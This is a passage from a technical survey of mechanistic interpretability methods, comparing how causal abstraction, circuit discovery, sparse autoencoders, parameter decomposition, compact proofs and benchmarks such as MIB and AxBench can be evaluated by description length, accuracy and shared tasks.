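A model with random weights cannot identify indirect objects. If nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model outputs its usual wrong answers. The right answers appear only after a swap, so the map must supply the computation that the model lacks.

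### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found a related problem without using powerful maps. They trained an MLP with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or checking separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a". The network is small enough to search all of its possible circuits.

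They first searched for circuits by running each subgraph on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted with an IIA of 100%, in 159 ways in total.

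As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

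Part of this abundance probably comes from the simplicity of the task. Apart from noise, XOR has four possible inputs and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Consistent with this, training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding more than four gates did not noticeably reduce it further. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

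In these experiments, choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### Limiting the map

Once the map can do part of the computation, it is part of the explanation, so its complexity has to count. An algorithm's short description can leave out much of this complexity. For the first adding network, a single angle specifies the rotation. For the digit-adding network, with 1,000 inputs and 19 possible values of t, the map has to place 18,000 combinations that no input produces. A short rule could generate all 18,000 placements, but it would have to add a and t itself, so the map would contain the algorithm even if the network did not.

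Probing researchers faced the same problem earlier and had to restrict the probe or count the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel, and add that probing researchers never settled how to weigh complexity against accuracy. Causal abstraction is a better test than probing of whether a network uses a variable, but it still needs a measure of simplicity.

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence supports this: the linear map's IIA followed Pythia-410M's progress, while the strongest map's did not. A rotation can also compute very little itself. However, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

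Linear maps can also miss variables that a network does use. For instance, no single direction encodes whether two coordinates have the same sign, although the next layer may compute this easily. Swapping both coordinates would transfer this variable, but also anything else that the network uses them for. Linear maps can still work for some curved representations. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear map can swap the whole plane that contains the circle. But when a linear map fails, as at the third layer of the equality network, the low score could mean either that the variable is absent or that the map is too weak to isolate it.

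*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) restricts the map further by fixing it in advance. The method keeps some of the network's activations as the variables of the reduced model and replaces the mechanisms behind the rest. Because the method learns no alignment, a high IIA cannot come from a map that has learned the task. However, the variables have to be visible in the chosen coordinates, so neurons with mixed meanings become a problem again.

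Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of overfitting and may not generalise. When they trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. But ordinary held-out data is not enough, because all their main results, including those for random networks, came from examples the map had not seen. The new inputs have to differ in a way that matters to the algorithm, as new names do here, and a person has to decide which differences matter. A failure on new names is also hard to interpret by itself, because the algorithm may be right and the map badly trained.

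The last option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour, or helps someone control it, may be good enough even if it is not the only one.

That is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything the user cares about. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, but two circuits for XOR may agree only on the tests they have passed so far. If a neuron belongs to only one of the circuits, they predict different effects from removing it. Either circuit is enough for predicting the network's ordinary outputs, but someone who plans to edit the network needs to test the removal first.

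## Comparing methods by length of description against accuracy

To account for the complexity of an explanation, one can plot it against accuracy. Most methods can gain accuracy by keeping more features, edges or probe parameters, which adds complexity, so each gives a curve instead of a single score. One method Pareto-dominates another if it is more accurate at every level of complexity. Researchers have drawn such curves with complexity measured in bits, by the number of active parts, and by the computation needed to check a mathematical proof.

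### Masks and added classifiers

An ordinary probe adds new weights on top of a network, and those weights may learn the task by themselves. The subnetwork probe in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) instead sets some of BERT's weights to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and trains a classification head on the output. For tagging, the head is a single linear layer.

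To find the subnetwork, they multiply each weight φᵢ by a mask Zᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimise

task loss with weights φᵢZᵢ + λ · (expected share of masks that are not zero)

The masks are random during training, and each has a parameter that makes values near 0 or near 1 more likely. Gradient descent adjusts these parameters together, much as in Edge Pruning. One mask can also cover a group of weights, such as a neuron or a whole matrix.

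Cao and colleagues compared their probe with an MLP probe that had one hidden layer and the same kind of head. They tested both on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (working out which word depends on which) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). They also ran both probes on a BERT whose layers had random weights, and on one whose word embeddings were random too. A good probe should score high on the trained network and low on the random ones.

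| Task | Trained BERT, subnetwork / MLP | Random layers, subnetwork / MLP | All random, subnetwork / MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 / 90.3 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 / 76.7 | 54.3 / 54.1 | 39.8 / 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 / 84.8 | 68.1 / 69.4 | 30.8 / 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe did better than the MLP probe on the trained network in every task. Cao and colleagues also describe it as less able to learn a task by itself, but the evidence for that is weaker. It scored much lower than the MLP probe only on named entities in the fully random network, and it scored slightly higher on part-of-speech tags in both random networks.

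They then varied the size of each probe and measured complexity as the number of bits needed to send its parameters. Each mask takes one bit. The MLP probe's parameters are real numbers, so the bits each one takes depend on precision, and they plotted results for both 1 and 32 bits per parameter. The subnetwork probe dominated the MLP probe even at 1 bit per parameter. For tagging and parsing, it was still accurate with 72 bits, one for each of the 72 weight matrices, while the MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits. The smallest MLP probe they tried has 1,536 weights in its hidden layer, so it needs far more than 72 bits even at 1 bit per weight.

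This comparison is fairly clean because both probes predict the same labels from the same network and their errors are in the same unit. But the 72 bits exclude the probe's head, as does the MLP probe's count, and a linear head for the 17 universal part-of-speech tags has about 13,000 weights. The MLP probe's description could also be shorter than 1 bit per parameter, because a weight that stays at its prior takes no bits in the variational code of Voita and Titov. A better code might therefore narrow the gap.

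A short mask is also sufficient only for a receiver who already has BERT's weights, which contain nearly all the information needed to parse. A subnetwork that can parse shows that those weights contain a parser of sorts, but because masking changes the computation, the intact BERT may never run it.

### Three descriptions in bits

One can attempt the same for an SAE, a circuit and a parameter decomposition, using figures from earlier sections. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 1,405 bits per token for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Elimadi found a circuit with 1,000 edges for indirect object identification in the standard model. VPD, the parameter decomposition, uses an average of 205 parts at each position.

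Naming k items out of N one after another takes k log₂ N bits, some of which go on their order. Naming them as a set takes

log₂ [ N! / (k! (N − k)!) ]

bits, because the fraction is the number of possible sets. The table gives both figures.

| Description | Bits as a list | Bits as a set | What it covers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 of 25,000 SAE features, with strengths | 1,405 | about 1,100 | One activation, for one token | 7% of the variance |
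| 1,000 of 32,491 circuit edges | about 15,000 | about 6,440 | One task, for all its sentences | 13% of the change in score |
| 205 of 9,972 VPD parts | about 2,700 | about 1,440 | 24 weight matrices, at one position | 0.23 nats of extra loss per token |

Taking 1,405 from the first column and 1,440 from the second would make the SAE and VPD look almost equal, but only because the two columns use different codes. Using one code throughout isn't enough to make the ranking meaningful.

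The three descriptions differ in what they cover and how often they must be sent. The SAE's bits describe a single point in a 12-layer network and must be sent again for every token, so a 15-token sentence takes about 21,000 bits. The circuit's bits are sent only once, which works out to 32 bits per sentence over the 200 sentences Elimadi tested. The VPD bits are also sent again for every token, but they cover the attention and MLP matrices of a whole network, which is not GPT-2. The SAE and the circuit also come from models with different weights, because Elimadi had trained GPT-2 further.

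The errors also have no common scale. Nobody has established how much extra loss is as bad as missing 7% of the variance, and the answer would depend on which 7% is missing. The description length also depends heavily on the error level chosen. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit has 512 edges and takes about 3,800 bits. At 90% it has 4,000 edges and takes about 17,500 bits. At 95% it has 16,000 edges and takes about 32,500 bits, or one bit for every edge in the network, which is no shorter than a plain list marking each edge yes or no.

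The figures also leave out the SAE's decoder, the circuit's weights and replacement values, and VPD's parts and the network that selects them, all of which are large. VPD's code, unlike the SAE's, doesn't include how strongly each part responds, because a receiver who has the parts can compute this by running them on the input.

How much these omissions matter depends on who receives the message. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish two receivers when they group VPD's parts into larger ones. Someone who wants descriptions for a whole dataset can get the list of parts once and then needs only indices, while someone who wants to understand a single token must also be sent the parts in use. Codes of this kind are therefore short only for receivers who will see a lot of data. At 8 bits per number, the 205 parts take between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits. The SAE's 65 decoder directions take about 400,000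 bits, although the activation they describe takes only 5,376.

### Sending the structure and the weights

A fuller code would describe both the diagram of an explanation and its parameters. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses such a code for a small linear classifier of animals and colours, assigning 16 bits to each box or wire in the diagram and 8 bits to each parameter. The classifier has 3 diagram elements and 256 parameters as one dense block, and 9 elements and 200 parameters when split into pieces that each receive only the input they use.

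| Bits per parameter | One dense block | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |
| 1 | 48 + 256 = 304 | 144 + 200 = 344 |

The 8-bit row comes from the paper, and in it the more structured description is shorter. The second row repeats the calculation with 1 bit per parameter, which makes the more structured description longer. Real weights need more than one bit, but the example shows that the total depends on how many bits each parameter counts for relative to the structure, so researchers have to decide this before they compare descriptions.

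The paper also arranges existing methods by how freely they may rewrite the model. Methods with more freedom can reveal more natural units of computation, but those units are harder to trace back to the original network, and description length doesn't measure this difficulty.

### Counting active parts

Using counts avoids having to choose a precision, but we still have to decide what one unit is. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when they compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once, using VPD, per-layer transcoders or cross-layer transcoders (whose features also feed later MLPs), and measured the increase in the model's loss.

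They counted sparsity in three ways: active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in the active units. A module is a transcoder layer or, for VPD, one of the two weight matrices in each MLP. The invented example below shows how much these counts can differ. It assumes 16 active units per module, with vectors of 768 numbers and MLPs of 3,072 neurons, as in their model.

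| Method | Units per module | Units per MLP output, on average | Active parameters per MLP, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 24,576 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 | 43,008 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 122,880 |

A VPD part of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, compared with 1,536 for a per-layer transcoder feature, and VPD uses parts from both MLP matrices. With equal counts per module, VPD would therefore have five times as many active parameters as the per-layer transcoder.

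VPD nevertheless dominated both kinds of transcoder under all three definitions. The third is the hardest test for VPD, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a unit that favors it. But VPD was trained on the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained, as usual, to reproduce each MLP's output. The increase in loss is measured on the final output, so VPD's training objective was much closer to the test. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is arguably unfair.

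They therefore trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output, in three ways. In clean-input training, each transcoder receives the activations of the original model. In error-propagating training, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In single-layer training, only one MLP is replaced at a time. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, for per-layer transcoders tested both in the way they were trained and in another way.

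| Training | Tested in the same way | Tested in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with errors passed on |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean input |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, VPD no longer dominated. Clean-input transcoders with 16 features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD's loss still hardly depended on the type of test. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an accurate replacement for an MLP should work whatever the other layers do, and that transcoders trained end to end learn to compensate for one another's errors. The mismatched results support this. A method can therefore look accurate for its description length because its parts correct one another, and a curve from a single type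 of test would not reveal this.

VPD's developers ran all of these tests, and some of their choices may have favoured it. The transcoders trained on 500 million tokens and VPD on about 13 billion, according to the reported settings. More training might have helped the transcoders. The network that selects VPD's parts also reads activations from all layers and from later positions in the text, whereas a transcoder feature reads one layer at one position. None of the three counts includes the selecting network. An independent comparison with equal training would be more convincing.

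The transcoders were more consistent across random seeds. With their usual objective, the average cosine similarity between closest counterparts was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders, compared with 0.48 and 0.52 for the two vectors that make up a VPD part. With end-to-end training, the per-layer transcoders' figure dropped to 0.44. A plot of length against accuracy does not show this consistency.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with an SAE on GPT-4 by the share of the original model's training that would give the same loss. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features left 10%, while replacing every layer of their small model with VPD left 8 to 27%. This measure puts errors from different models in one unit, but it isn't quite fair because loss falls slowly late in training, so the same increase in loss corresponds to losing a larger share of a long run than of a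 short one. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison also assumes both models had used their compute about equally well.

### Explanations as proofs

The most demanding way to combine length and accuracy is to turn the explanation into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements of the form "this network's average accuracy is at least b". Running the network on every input proves the exact figure, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the network. A bound of zero is always true and needs no computation. An explanation is useful if it gives a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

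The first part of each proof is a general argument that, for any network, a certain computation on the weights can never return more than the true accuracy. The second part is a record of running that computation on the network in question. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). They measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

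They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers, with the attention weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

The network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues' "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (50, 20, 10, 30), it checks sequences such as (50, 20, 20, 30) and (50, 10, 10, 30). Because attention takes a weighted average over the input tokens, the network must be right on the original input if it is right on all of these simpler ones. The computation required therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, rather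 than with the fourth power or more.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by treating the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Wherever this is only approximately true, the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of the difference, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. VPD's adversary is a weaker version because it finds the worst masks it can without covering all cases, as a proof must.

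They wrote 102 proof strategies, and the table shows six of them with each one's average bound over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters that the explanation leaves open and the proof has to fill in by computation.

| Proof | FLOPs | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
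| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. Some of that loss reflects flaws in the explanation. Among proofs that treat attention as depending on a single direction, the bound tended to be tighter for networks in which this was closer to true, even though the proofs were equally long.

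But some of the loss reflects the skill of whoever writes the proof. The two sub-cubic rows rest on the same understanding of the network and differ in one algebraic step. Suppose a score is the sum of 10y and −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but taking the minimum of each term separately gives 0 and −10, so the proof guarantees only that the score is at least −10. Moving −10y into the first term before taking the minimum gives the correct bound of 0. In the table, a step of this kind doubles the proven accuracy, so a weak bound may be due to a bad explanation or a clumsy proof.

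### Settling a dispute between explanations

Even so, proofs have distinguished between explanations when other tests could not. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and 14,400 pairs. Two earlier papers had explained these networks in incompatible ways. According to one, the networks multiply matrices that represent the reorderings. According to the other, their neurons respond to certain subsets of the reorderings, called cosets.

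Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations, in which the reorderings permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights. To turn this explanation into a proof, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly. They computed the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to find the lead.

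On 100 networks, the new explanation gave a proven lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% every time. The bound from the new explanation was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from the explanation in specific, identifiable ways. Without those networks, the average was 91.7%.

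They also repeated the interventions that had been used to support the coset account, on a network for which that account could not be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The proof was therefore the more discriminating test here. But they warn against treating a bound of 0% as a refutation, since the coset account does describe something real about the neurons, and a less pessimistic proof might have used it to reach a higher bound. I think a tight bound from a compact proof is, in general, strong evidence for an explanation, while a failed bound is only weak evidence against it.

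Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP. In their networks, which add numbers modulo 59, earlier work had described what the MLP computes but not how, except by listing its output for every input. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The standard error bound for such approximations, which depends on the widths of the rectangles and the slope of the curve, gave them a non-trivial bound on the MLP's error. Computing this bound takes time that grows with the number of weights, instead of the number of weights times the number of inputs, and a proof that reads every weight can hardly be shorter.

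Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations because the proofs reflect many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for. Compact proofs also come closest to providing a common scale, since any explanation that yields a bound on the network's accuracy can go on the same plot. A probe alone doesn't yield such a bound, because predicting a label from activations doesn't show how accurate the network is.

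### Errors that compound

However, every known case is tiny. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial. They call this compounding structureless noise, and suspect there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors don't accumulate.

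Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could build a proof from a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. This would remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each network. If ε_ℓ is the largest possible error after layer ℓ, then

ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ ε_{ℓ−1} + (new error at layer ℓ)

where K_ℓ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If each layer can double a difference and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and about 410 after twelve. The true error may stay small throughout, because layers rarely stretch an error by the maximum, but the proof can't assume that.

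For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bound was informative within a single MLP layer but meaningless for the whole network. Much of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. When training penalized these interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes each layer easier to bound but does not stop errors from compounding.

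Gross and colleagues suggest another option, which is to replace the worst-case guarantee with an estimate that is good on average. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for MLPs with random weights. The method tracks the mean, the covariances and some higher statistics of the activations from layer to layer and drops the rest. The paper measures the squared error of the predicted average output against the FLOPs used, and compares the method with sampling, which runs the network on random inputs. For networks of width n, it proves that reaching a squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, if ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons,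 the method was in some cases over 100 times better than sampling.

Like a compact proof, the method trades compute against accuracy, but small errors no longer ruin the result. However, a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no mechanism for the method to find. Trained networks contain structure that may affect the statistics the method drops, and their behaviour is harder to estimate.

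### What a common measure has to fix

A fair comparison has to hold constant the object described, the measure of error, the inputs, and the code that sender and receiver share. The table shows what each comparison used.

| | Subnetwork and MLP probes | VPD and transcoders, matched | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Labels, given BERT | Four MLPs of one model | Accuracy of one network |
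| Error | Wrong labels | Increase in loss | Gap between proven and true accuracy |
| Inputs | The same labelled sentences | The same text collection | Every possible input |
| Length | Bits, for a receiver who has BERT | Three counts, with no shared code | FLOPs |

The object being described is the hardest choice to settle, because it determines which methods can be compared. If the object is a set of labels, probes and masks can be compared. If it is a layer's contribution to the output, SAEs, transcoders and VPD can be compared, and a circuit can be included only if it is meant to work on ordinary text rather than one task. I doubt any single object would suit all of these methods.

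A description can be short because it covers few inputs. A circuit for sentences about Mary and John only has to handle those sentences, while an SAE has to handle any text. Proofs are further limited because nobody can formally define the distribution of natural language, so a theorem about a language model has to refer to a particular dataset.

A description can leave out only what the receiver already has. If the receiver has the network, a circuit's description needs to specify only the choice of edges, but an SAE's description must also include its decoder, which isn't part of the network. If the receiver doesn't have the network, the circuit's description must include its weights as well. Either convention is defensible as long as it applies to every method on the plot.

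Even then, a ranking may hold only at one level of error, as it did for the circuits of Elimadi's two models.

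## Comparing methods on shared tasks

Researchers can also set length aside, give several methods the same task and measure which does it best. This lets them compare an SAE with methods that aren't meant to describe a network, such as prompting it.

### Circuits on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding the edges behind a behaviour, and the causal-variable track tests methods for finding features that play the role of one variable in an algorithm. The tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

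In the circuit track, each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the method gets two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds edges that help produce the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how much the circuits' behavior differs from the full network's, so zero is best. Circuits with a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size would have a CPR of 0.8, and circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2 would have a CPR of 1.2, but both would have a CMD of 0.2.

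These scores depend only weakly on circuit size. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and only a hundredth from circuits with under 1%. Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit with 1% of the edges, another needs 3%, and smaller circuits reproduce nothing. Their CMDs would differ by only about 0.02.

The table gives some of the results. For the last column, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from this circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

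| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
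| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best overall. Patching every edge in turn measures exactly the effects that EAP estimates, yet it did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits built from whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

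*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB's private test data. Three teams entered circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores of several existing methods and got the strongest CPRs. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the training examples, and got especially good CMDs. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method seems to depend on the metric.

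The averaging method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. These scores must come from different selections of edges, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. Researchers looking for a circuit for this task therefore have to decide first whether it should perform the task well or behave like the network.

### Variables on the MIB benchmark

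In the causal-variable track, a method receives an algorithm and one of its variables, X, and picks features of an activation to match it. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs of a base input b and a source input c for which

algorithm(b, with X from c) = network(b, with the features from c)

For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If the algorithm takes the carry from the second sum, its answer to the first changes from 42 to 32. The chosen features pass on this pair if replacing their values with those from the second sum also makes the network output 32.

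DAS learns new directions for each variable, whereas training with neurons or SAE features only selects which existing neurons or features to swap. The neurons here are coordinates of the running vector. The table gives the average IIA over layers, in per cent, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
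| Position of the right answer, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its features for the variable in question. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative, since both sets existed beforehand and the same procedure selected from them. SAE features were generally no better than neurons, even though the comparison left out the inner MLP neurons that worked well for Arora and colleagues. The main exception was a city's continent in Gemma-2. On the benchmark's website, Mueller and colleagues add that SAEs sometimes come close to the best methods and sometimes to the worst.

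A method can also score low because the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm. For the carry variable, every method performed at chance on Gemma-2 and only somewhat better on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

One team in the shared task added a non-linear function to DAS. On Llama-3.1, this raised the average IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The function did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear features may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on random networks. The gains are hard to interpret until someone runs the same random-network control here.

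MIB has a separate leaderboard for each track because circuit and feature scores measure different things and can't be converted into each other. CMD is a distance averaged over circuit sizes, and IIA is the share of swaps that succeed. A circuit with a CMD of 0.03 reproduces a behaviour, but we can't tell from it what any activation inside it represents. Features with an IIA of 76% represent a variable fairly well at one point in the network, but they don't show how the network computes that variable or uses it afterwards.

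### Detecting and steering concepts

Other comparisons use tasks that could be useful in practice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and whether they could steer a model to write about it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatically written labels of a public SAE's features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some of which used related words in a different sense.

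To test steering, the researchers altered the model's activations while it answered ten instructions per concept. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
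| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
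| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

The SAE did poorly on both tasks, but most of the gap in detection comes from the labels. Using the training texts instead of the labels to choose the feature raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often did contain a suitable feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection test is also rather easy, since simple word counts do about as well as the SAE feature chosen with the training texts.

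The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than the SAE, which fits the earlier evidence that a network does not necessarily use a direction that can be decoded from it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled SAE features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these features, the SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. However, they had first filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches. In AxBench the concepts are fixed in advance, so a method can't drop the ones it handles badly. Their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user asks for.

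The broadest test of detection is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and compares a classifier trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations with one trained on SAE features of the same activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SAE classifier did not outperform the one trained directly on activations in any of the settings, which included scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

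Peng and colleagues attribute this to the information that an SAE loses in reconstruction, but that loss cannot be the full explanation. An SAE could still have made the remaining information easier for a simple classifier to use, especially with few labels, but in the experiments it did not.

### Success and coherence

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, put SAEs, probes and two "lenses" into one framework. The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores, so each of its features is simply a token. The tuned lens applies a learned linear map first. In the framework, every method translates an activation x into features, changes one of them and translates the result back into an activation x̂′:

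z = σ(xD), z′ = Edit(z), x̂′ = g(z′)

For the lenses and SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature to α times the largest entry of z. For a probe, they add α times the probe's weights directly to the activation. Because α means something different for each method, they compare edits by their relative size, ‖x̂′ − x‖/‖x‖.

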